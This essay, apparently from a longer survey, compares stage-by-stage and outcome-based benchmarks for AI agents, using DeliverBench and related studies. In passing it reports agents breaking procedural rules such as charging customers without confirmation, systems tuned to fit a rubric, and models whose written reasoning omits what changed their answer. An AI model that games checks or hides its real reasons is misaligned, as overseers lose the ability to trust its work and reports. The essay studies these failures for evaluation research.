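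In the refinancing project, an agent arranges new loans for a digital infrastructure company in 13 subtasks. It first examines the company's finances, permits, equipment and taxes. It then turns the findings into a presentation for lenders and a set of loan terms, builds a financial model on those terms, answers the lenders' questions and prepares the documents for signing. If a permit is missing in the second subtask and nobody resolves the problem, the agent must still list the permit as an open condition in the last subtask.

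Of the 661 input files in the benchmark, 423 arrive after work has begun. Simulated clients and reviewers also respond to what the agent submits. For example, the lenders' questions depend on the documents the agent sent them, so two agents may get different ones.

The agent keeps its own files throughout a project, so later subtasks use carried-over inputs. Liu and colleagues never replaced a faulty file with a correct one, because they wanted early work to affect later work as it does for a real client. An agent can therefore pass on an early mistake or go back and repair it. But nobody ran the same subtasks with reference inputs, so it is hard to find the cause of a low score late in a project.

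### From single criteria to a project score

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, decides whether the files meet each criterion. It assesses a subtask's files as the agent submitted them, using only the information available at that point. The project's *process score* is the average of its subtask scores.

The final score covers the files as they stand at handover and combines three groups of criteria:

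- *Artifact quality*: 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria, applied again to the final versions of the files.
- *Cross-file consistency*: 313 criteria on whether the files agree, for example on the totals in a report and a workbook.
- *Package acceptance*: 172 criteria on the whole collection, for example whether every required file is there and the recipient can tell what remains to be done.

Some criteria describe requirements, which earn credit, and others describe faults, which cost credit. Each has a weight from 1 to 10, and they all enter one calculation:

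final score = 100 × (weight of requirements met − weight of faults found) ÷ weight of all requirements.

In an invented example, the requirements have a total weight of 200. A package that meets requirements with a combined weight of 150 but contains a fault with a weight of 10 scores 70. Negative scores count as zero. Some faults are fatal and set the score to zero, however good the rest of the package is.

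### Scores for seven systems

Each of the seven models attempted every project once, using agent software, such as Codex or Claude Code, from its own developer or another company. The table gives averages over the 11 projects, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last column counts the packages that reached 75 points, the threshold Liu and colleagues use for a successful delivery.

| Model | Process score | Final score | Gap | Packages at 75 or above |
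|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 | 0 |

Claude scored at least 90 on 75 of the 150 subtasks, GPT on 54, and the other models on at most 40. The final score was lower than the process score in 69 of the 77 pairs of system and project. The drop was sometimes large, as in a due diligence project (an investor's check of a company before a deal), where Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks but scored 54.6 on the final package.

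The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Claude leads GPT by 1.3 points and scored higher in only seven of the 11 projects, although it took five times as long. Kimi was fifth on subtasks but delivered the best package in five projects, more than any other model. It ranks fourth on final scores because its refinancing package got zero, evidently for a fatal fault. If it had matched the other six systems' average of about 37 on that project, it would have come third. GLM may have been at a disadvantage because its software didn't let it view PDFs and images directly.

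Newer models are better at such work but still far from reliable. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 tasks from healthcare and finance. Each task consisted of a short request and a folder of mixed documents, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of healthcare attempts and 11.3% of finance attempts. Its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% and 23.9%.

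### A correction that reached only the change note

In the due diligence project on a manufacturing group, new feedback corrected one of the group's 2026 payments from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM entered the correct amount in its workbook's change note but left the old one in the working schedule for capital expenditure. The rest of the calculation uses that schedule, so it still included 5.9 million yuan too much.

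A test of a single stage could easily miss this error. GLM had read the feedback and recorded the right number, so it would have met a criterion that only required the workbook to mention the correction. But the next stage takes the old amount from the schedule. The change note may even make matters worse, because a reader will assume the calculation is up to date.

In the audit project, all seven systems met the four criteria that dealt directly with the reviewers' comments. Only four carried the changes into all the affected files, and only one met the criterion that a reader can trace the changes from file to file. For example, GPT's audit summary included a warning that nobody had verified whether the records under test were complete, but its detailed workpaper still described the sample as complete.

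Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested this skill with shorter editing tasks. In one, an agent has to enter a corrected electricity total for California in a workbook, update a presentation chart and the conclusions that depend on the total, and change nothing else. The 50 hardest tasks each involve a workbook, a presentation and a document. Three commercial agents returned a complete set of readable files in 92% to 100% of these tasks, but no set met all the requirements.

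The tasks were possible, since the reference solutions passed every check. But the 50 tasks are variations on four business scenarios, and the checks sometimes require exact wording, so they may have rejected some acceptable files. The zero shows that none of the agents' work passed a strict and rather narrow test, but some of it may still have been useful.

Files can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In DAYJOB, Qwen 3.8 Max compared the cost of processing checks in-house with the cost of outsourcing the work. It counted electronic payments as printed checks, and so assumed 2,838 checks for 2025 instead of 138. The resulting recommendation was to outsource, which would have cost more at the true volume. If every file in such a package used 2,838, the package would pass a consistency criterion. To catch the error, a tester has to compare the number with the source documents, ideally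 at the stage where the agent first counts the checks.

### A missing workbook that the agent rebuilt

In the forensic investigation, Claude got zero on the second of 14 subtasks because it didn't submit the required workbook reconciling the transaction records. During the third, it noticed that the workbook was missing and that references in its new analysis would be broken. It rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows of transactions, from data it had extracted earlier. Its final package scored 84.1, the best result in this project.

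This repair was probably easier than finding GLM's outdated payment would have been, because a missing file is easy to notice when other files refer to it, while an outdated number looks like any other number. Claude also still had the extracted data. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments by Bu and colleagues, later stages recovered far better from an early error when they had access to the original problem.

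The zero stays in the process score, which is 86.4 for this project, while the final score covers the rebuilt workbook. Claude's other 13 subtasks averaged 93.0, so without the zero the final score would have been nine points below the process score instead of two. The gap between the scores therefore depends on both the errors an agent passed on and the errors it repaired. A small gap can mean that little went wrong, or that a lot went wrong and the agent fixed most of it.

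The rebuilt workbook did not make the package ready to use, either. It scored 100 on consistency between files but only 60 on acceptance, partly because it didn't explain clearly enough which authorizations were outstanding and in what order to review and release the report.

DeliverBench gives no overall rate of successful repairs. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports one for simulated business workflows, where a program checks each goal. After failing a check, agents met the same goal within seven further checks 88% of the time in the shortest workflows and 73% in the longest. These agents learned from the failed check that something was wrong, so agents that have to find their own mistakes, as Claude did, probably repair fewer of them.

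### What the gap measures

Liu and colleagues infer from their results that "task-level capability does not simply compose into delivery". The gap averages 14.8 points across all systems and projects. Accumulated error is an obvious explanation, but the two scores use partly different criteria, which could also have produced the gap.

Fatal faults explain very little. Only two of the 77 packages scored zero, and without them the average gap is still 14.0 points.

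The additional criteria don't seem to be the main cause either. The systems' average scores ranged from 50.9 to 73.0 for consistency and 56.1 to 74.3 for acceptance, but only 38.1 to 65.7 for artifact quality, which used criteria taken from the subtasks. Five systems had process scores above 70, but none scored above 65.7 when the judge applied a selection of the same criteria to the final files.

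Later work may have damaged those files or left them out of date, which would be accumulated error. But the 1,150 criteria that the judge applied twice may also be harder than the other 2,678, or have more weight in the final score. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same criteria at both points would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The gap also varies greatly between projects. It averages 31 points in a project on business strategy and 26 in both the interior design and due diligence projects, and these three account for half of the total. In a project on trading strategies, four of the seven systems scored higher on the final package than on the subtasks. Every system lost about 17 points or more in the due diligence project, so Claude's fall there from 88.4 to 54.6 looks less like a failure specific to Claude. The project or its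 final criteria must account for part of that drop.

Three other benchmarks give cleaner evidence that work can deteriorate over successive steps. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit a document and then undo the edit, ten times over, and compared the result with the original after each pair of edits. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2 out of 100 after the first pair and 73.1 after the tenth. The researchers used the same measure throughout, so a change in criteria can't explain the decline. Early scores were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first pair, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

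In *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), models build data pipelines, chains of programs in which each table depends on earlier ones. GPT-5's pipelines scored 62.0 when every part received reference inputs, but the same pipelines scored 30.8 when a part earned no credit if anything it depended on was wrong. The difference shows how much of the pipeline depends on faulty parts, although the stricter score may exaggerate the damage because it doesn't allow for repair.

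*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, though its 32 projects are everyday rather than professional. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within complete projects than on the same subtasks in isolation, judged by the same criteria. No system finished a whole project, and the best completed 38.5% of the subtasks. As in the fruit-fly study, though, the drop combines the effects of errors carried over from earlier subtasks with the difficulty of managing a long assignment.

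Liu and colleagues are therefore probably right that good work on the subtasks doesn't guarantee a good package, but the 14.8 points don't measure the effect of carried-over errors. The researchers could estimate that effect by rerunning some late subtasks from correct versions of the earlier files and comparing the scores.

### Eleven projects and one check of the judge

The 77 results are weaker evidence than 77 independent results would be, because they come from seven systems working once each on the same 11 projects. The average gap is positive in ten of the 11 projects, so its direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is much less certain. The average for similar projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21 points, and even that range assumes the projects are a random sample. They are not, since the researchers needed experts willing to supply complete records,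 and four of the projects are in finance.

Liu and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its decisions with those of experts on GPT-5.6 Sol's final packages in three projects. They agreed on 446 of 478 decisions, or 93.3%. Even if all 32 disagreements had been in the same direction, they would have changed an unweighted score by less than seven points, about half of GPT's gap. But the experts reviewed only final packages, so this check couldn't show whether the judge was too generous with the subtasks, which would make the gap too large.

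The check also can't show whether the judge treated all seven systems alike. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol belong to the same model family, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that judges often favour their own work and that of related models, even on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. In a medical benchmark, GPT-5 rated its own answers about four points higher than a panel of judges did. Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers.

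A four-point bias would be enough to change the ranking in DeliverBench, where GPT's final score is 3.4 points higher than Qwen's. It would matter less for the gap between GPT's process and final scores, because a judge that favoured GPT would probably raise both.

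## How the cases compare and what can be said against stage tests

The table compares nine of the tests described so far. The last column gives something that the score for the final result didn't show.

| Test | Who defined the stages | Input to later stages | Answer key | How scores combine | What the outcome score missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANORAMA (patents) | Researchers, from office actions | Reference | Examiners' rulings and citations | Kept separate | Which document defeated which claim |
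| PatEx-Bench (patents) | Researchers, from the agent's search record | Carried over | Examiners' decisions and citations | Kept separate | Correct decisions without the examiner's evidence |
| Six checks by Cao and colleagues (customer service) | Researchers, from the company's policy | Whole conversation | None; a model judge applies the policy | One failure voids the run | Broken rules and false statements |
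| MedR-Bench (medicine) | Researchers, from case reports | Both kinds | Case reports | Kept separate | Examinations the model never requested |
| SDBench (medicine) | Researchers | Carried over | Published diagnoses and a price list | Accuracy and cost kept separate | Unnecessary tests |
| PILOT-Bench (law) | Legal tradition | Same case record for every stage | A tribunal's decisions | Kept separate | Skill at naming the issue |
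| SciCode (science) | Scientists, from their own programs | Usually carried over | The scientists' code | Every step must pass | Partly correct programs |
| PaperBench (science) | Researchers and the papers' authors | Carried over | Rubrics written with the authors | Weighted average | Sound code that didn't reproduce the findings |
| DeliverBench (business) | Researchers and experts, from project records | Carried over | Rubrics checked by experts | Average, next to a separate final score | Good stages behind a poor package |

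Where the stages come from affects who can use the scores. Lawyers learn to separate issue, rule, application and conclusion, so a law firm would know how to act on a low score for naming issues. The stages in PatEx-Bench follow the agent's tools, so the scores are useful to a developer who wants to improve the agent's searches but less useful to an examiner. Whoever defines the stages can also leave out one that is hard to score, as PILOT-Bench did with application.

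Reference inputs show whether the AI has a particular skill, and carried-over inputs show how it would do on the whole job. MedR-Bench is the only test in the table that ran the same stage with both kinds of input, so it could estimate how many wrong diagnoses came from missing findings.

An answer key taken from real decisions measures agreement with the people who made them, and a rubric measures agreement with its authors' idea of good work. Separate scores help a developer decide what to fix. An all-or-nothing score estimates how often a client could use the work without changes. A weighted average estimates how much of the required work was done, and it gives partial credit even if the main finding is missing.

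### Good results by an unexpected route

Most stage tests assume a particular sequence of steps, but an AI may reach a good result by a sequence that no expert uses. Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed*. PoSyMed is a platform where researchers analyse biological data with the help of an AI assistant. Their test of the assistant has 120 questions about uploaded files, such as which tool to try first. Each question comes with a list of expected steps, such as fetching the file, analysing it, searching the catalogue of tools and writing the answer. An AI model graded the answers, and a separate score measured how closely the assistant's steps matched the list.

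All four models scored consistently high on their answers, but their step scores varied much more because they often skipped steps and still answered well. Süwer and colleagues then excused reasonable omissions when the final answer was correct, and the step scores rose considerably. The researchers attribute the original gap to a strict benchmark rather than poor use of tools.

This is plausible, but excusing omissions could only raise the scores. It also makes the step score depend on the outcome, so testers can no longer use it to catch a correct answer that the assistant reached without doing the work. This is a real concern because the files are well-known public datasets, including one on iris flowers that many statistics courses use. One question is whether the classes in that file are balanced, and the expected answer is that there are 50 flowers of each kind. A model may well know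 this without opening the file, but if it didn't open a file of a hospital's unpublished data, it would be guessing. Testers could check whether the model is answering from memory by deleting some of the flowers and seeing whether the answer changes.

Anthropic's 2026 guidance for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states the case for grading results most clearly. It warns that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee, so it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, but still recommends that a judge check that the agent's steps were safe. The case for grading results gets stronger as AI improves, because lists of expected steps usually describe how people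 or earlier models worked.

Anthropic's own example, however, is a problem for outcome scores too. In τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but the model failed the task because τ²-bench scores the final database and the agent's final message, and the expected result didn't allow for this solution. The airline might also disagree that using the loophole was better.

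*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests of tool use, describes a clearer mistake in the same benchmark. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The benchmark still failed the agent because the answer key required 1628. Separate checks showed that the database and all five expected actions were correct, which narrowed the problem to the message in a way that a single pass or fail could not.

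### Which steps a test should require

The best reply to the objection about routes is to require only the steps that matter for some reason other than habit. One examiner may read the drawings first and another the claims, and a test has no reason to prefer either. But some steps are necessary even when the result is correct:

- **Law.** An American bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed transaction has to give the customer an address for it.
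- **Safety.** A nurse checks a patient's name before giving a drug, because one day two patients on the ward will have similar names.
- **The reader's need to check.** An examiner cites the passages behind a rejection so that the applicant can answer it.

A tester who isn't sure about a step can assume the result is correct and consider who could still reasonably complain if the step were missing. If no one but the benchmark's designers could complain, the step is customary.

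Some recent benchmarks restrict what an agent may do without prescribing a route. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a *valid success* only when the agent reaches the goal and commits no violations:

valid success = success × (1 if there are no committed violations, otherwise 0).

The benchmark counts a violation only if the forbidden action takes effect. If the system refuses the agent's request, the benchmark only logs the attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business agents, lets the agent ask extra questions as long as it meets all the final requirements. In 30 cases it also checks the final response for duties that can't be checked in the database, such as keeping a hotel's internal classification confidential.

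Violation rates are hard to interpret unless the rules are sorted in this way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench. In 48 of these runs (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. The rules cover confirmations, checks after an action and the mandatory use of certain tools. The 83% includes violations that are wrong in themselves, such as charging a customer without confirmation, and violations that do no harm if the answer is correct, such as doing a calculation without the required tool. Skipping the tool habitually will still produce some wrong answers. Cao and colleagues separate the two kinds to some extent by recording repeated and unnecessary tool calls without voiding a success because of them.

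### Letting experts compare the finished work

Experts can also judge finished work without a list of expected steps. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses this approach on a large scale. It has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and any source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged the model's work at least as good as a human professional's.

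Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original study, reached 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI published no result for the later GPT-6 Astra.

Such comparisons give full credit for approaches that nobody anticipated, and they let experts weigh faults roughly as a client would. For a company choosing between two systems, a win rate is probably more useful than a set of stage scores. But a win rate counts a narrow loss and a disaster the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts grade GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, roughly one in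 55 of all its deliverables was catastrophic.

GDPval also leaves out one stage of the work. A professional often has to find out what the client wants and where the relevant data are, but GDPval's standard instructions supply all the context needed, much as a reference input does. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5's work got worse, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

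The study's figures on working time also help to explain why a reader's need to check matters. Suppose someone has a model attempt a task, reviews the result and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time,

where *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. A human needed 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a human, so it needed about 4.5 minutes, and *w* was 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, which makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

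If *w* rises to 85%, about the level of the 2026 models, and nothing else changes, the total falls to 174 minutes, and review takes up more than 60% of it. As models improve, review takes the largest share of the time, so steps that make work easier to check, such as giving the source of every figure, become more valuable.

### What the answer keys cost

Another objection is that stage tests need too much expert labour. In *PROTEA*, Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (2026) describe a Sony tool for improving chains of language-model calls. They observe that development teams often have correct answers only for the final output, because reference answers for every intermediate step take a lot of work to produce and teams rarely maintain them. The labour grows with the number of steps. In the AgentEval study, Guo and colleagues needed 987 step ratings for 150 cases, or six to seven per case. Setting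 up their method for a new kind of work takes about 20 to 30 hours.

But having experts judge results is not cheap either. At median wages, a GDPval review cost about $86. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine comparisons for each model on each of the 220 tasks, which comes to about $170,000 per model. The real figure may be lower, since $86 is the average for an expert's first review of a task and later ones are probably quicker. Still, testers must pay for new reviews whenever a new model appears, but they can reuse an answer key. So expert comparison is probably cheaper for a single choice between two systems, while an answer key is probably cheaper for testing every new version of a system.

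Records of past work take less effort to collect, but they have gaps, as the patent examiners' citations do. Kawamura and colleagues instead have a language model work backwards from the correct final answer, writing what each earlier step should have produced to support it. This is quick, but it assumes a single route to the answer and relies on hindsight. In a patent case, the expected search result would probably be the document that the final decision relies on, even if a competent examiner had little reason to look for it. The generated answers are safer as hints for a developer, who can edit or replace them in PROTEA, than as an answer key for ranking models.

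### Whether a model can judge a single step

Because human grading is expensive, most stage tests that can't be graded by code rely on model judges. Guo and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human experts using *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 for steps that people considered good, 0.76 for failing steps and 0.69 for borderline ones, where a reliable verdict is most needed.

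Judging whole products doesn't seem to be any easier. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with experts on 66%. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used the same tasks as GDPval, three small models agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. These percentages can't be compared directly with the kappa figures, which also come from different tasks. But a narrow question, such as whether a cited paragraph mentions a light sensor, should usually be easier to settle than which of two reports is better. Guo and colleagues similarly say that checking a step is generally easier than producing it. Applying a legal rule to disputed facts is probably an exception.

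Small error rates add up across steps, which is the greater danger for stage tests. Guo and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 7%. If that rate applies to every sound step and the judge's errors are independent, the judge would wrongly flag at least one step in about 35% of perfect six-step runs. A rule that fails a run after one failed check would reject many good runs. An average score would be affected much less, and so would a comparison between systems, as long as the judge treats them alike.

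Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each aspect of the work, letting judges answer "Unknown" when they don't have enough information, and frequently comparing their verdicts with those of human experts. It also advises grading with code instead of a model wherever possible. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found that verdicts can change between runs when a model both generates the rubric and applies it, which is a good reason to fix the rubric in advance.

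### Separating the first fault from its consequences

Most failing steps in the AgentEval study had inherited their failure from an earlier one. Guo and colleagues' method for finding the first fault works as follows:

1. A program reconstructs which steps used the output of which earlier steps.
2. The judge scores the steps in order, from 1 to 5. It sees the earlier outputs that a step relied on, but not the scores they received.
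3. If a step falls below the threshold, the program looks at the steps that fed directly into it. If all of them passed, the failing step is a *root cause*. Otherwise the program treats the failure as inherited from the lowest-scoring of them.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a coat, but the agent looks up an order for a pair of shoes. It then gives a wrong reason for the refund and sends a confusing message. A plain count gives three errors, while this method traces the wrong reason to the lookup and the confusing message to the wrong reason.

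The method identified the right root cause 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge without the record of dependencies. Human experts agreed on 81% of root causes, so there is limited room for improvement. When the method was wrong, the true cause was only one step away in 72% of cases. Accuracy fell to 61% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, 55% on its airline tasks and 52% on a benchmark of software repairs, none of which Guo and colleagues had designed their error categories for. The method still detected at least 78% of failing steps on these tasks, so it was much better at detecting failures than at identifying their causes.

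The third rule also misses new mistakes in steps that follow a failed one, because it always counts those steps as having inherited the failure. If the agent had looked up the wrong order and also miscalculated the refund, the method would attribute the failure only to the lookup. The method also made errors where several failing branches met, or where the true cause was at least three steps back. Searching the whole chain for the lowest score raised accuracy to 75%, but it also identified the wrong step more often (14% of the time, up from 6%).

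Guo and colleagues tested the attributions by replacing the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs and scoring the later steps again. Those scores improved in 26 of the runs. The method resembles the input swaps in the fruit-fly study. Part of the improvement, however, may reflect the effect of a better context on the judge.

In a four-month trial with 18 engineers, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The first figure comes from a survey and the second from system logs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. More convincingly, the engineers traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off the company policy when the agent retrieved it. Fixing the bug lowered the failure rate by eight percentage points. An outcome score would have counted these failures without showing that so many had the same cause.

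### Work tuned to the rubric

When developers use a test to improve a system, the system's score can rise faster than the quality of its work. Stage tests are particularly prone to this because they often reward a system for including a step. Anthropic notes that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Anthropic's own team therefore added questions that the model should answer from memory.

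PROTEA's automatic mode shows how hard such gains can be to interpret. The tool rewrites the instructions for a step, runs the whole chain again and keeps the change if repeated checks show a better score. On a course-scheduling task, the score rose from 0.186 to 0.800 within three rounds. But the test used a single query, 0.800 was the best result of the three rounds, and the tool optimised the same kind of score that it reported. The higher score may therefore reflect a much better schedule or only one that fits the judge's scoring more closely. A separate study of document inspection is better evidence, because human labels determined whether the answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9% after developers revised the instructions with PROTEA's help.

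Outcome scores can be tuned in the same way. In GDPval, extra instructions to check the layout and correctness of files raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. They also removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A client would welcome this, but it means experts' preferences depend partly on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the study and was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

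The best protection is to keep some stage tests and some outcome tests away from the people who tune the system. If the system's stage scores rise but its scores on the private outcome tests don't, it has probably learned the rubric. If outcomes improve but scores on the private stage tests don't, the system may have found a shortcut or a new and better route, and someone would have to read the runs to find out which.

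### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Some stage tests score the model's written reasoning, as MedR-Bench does with explanations of a diagnosis. But the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a convincing explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

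A score for written reasoning is still useful if testers interpret it narrowly. It can show whether the argument supports the conclusion, which matters to an applicant answering an office action or a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. It can't show that the model would reason the same way in the next case. To learn what a model relied on, testers can change the input and see whether the answer changes, as Knappich and colleagues did when they withheld the earlier patent. Testers can also score actions instead of explanations. A log shows whether an agent opened a document, whatever the agent later wrote, but not whether the document influenced the decision.

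### When the result is enough

A computer-checked proof is the clearest case in which an outcome score is enough. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, and the AI writes a proof in which every line must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A program checks each inference and rejects the proof if any fails. It doesn't matter whether the AI found the proof by insight or after thousands of failed attempts. Checking the final proof also checks the reasoning, because the steps are the product, whereas a school mathematics problem can have a correct answer despite faulty reasoning. People only have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

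Few professional products allow such a complete check. A program that passes its tests comes fairly close, but only for the situations the tests cover. An outcome score can still be enough for ordinary work if a competent person can see the important faults in the product, nobody has a right to a particular procedure, and an easy default wouldn't score well. Brochure design meets these conditions, since the client can look at the brochure and doesn't need to know how the designer made it. Booking a flight doesn't, because the passenger has to agree to the price first.

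The purpose of the test also matters. A buyer who only wants to know which of two systems designs better brochures can compare the brochures, but the developer of the losing system will probably need to know whether the system misread the brief, chose poor pictures or broke the layout when exporting the file.
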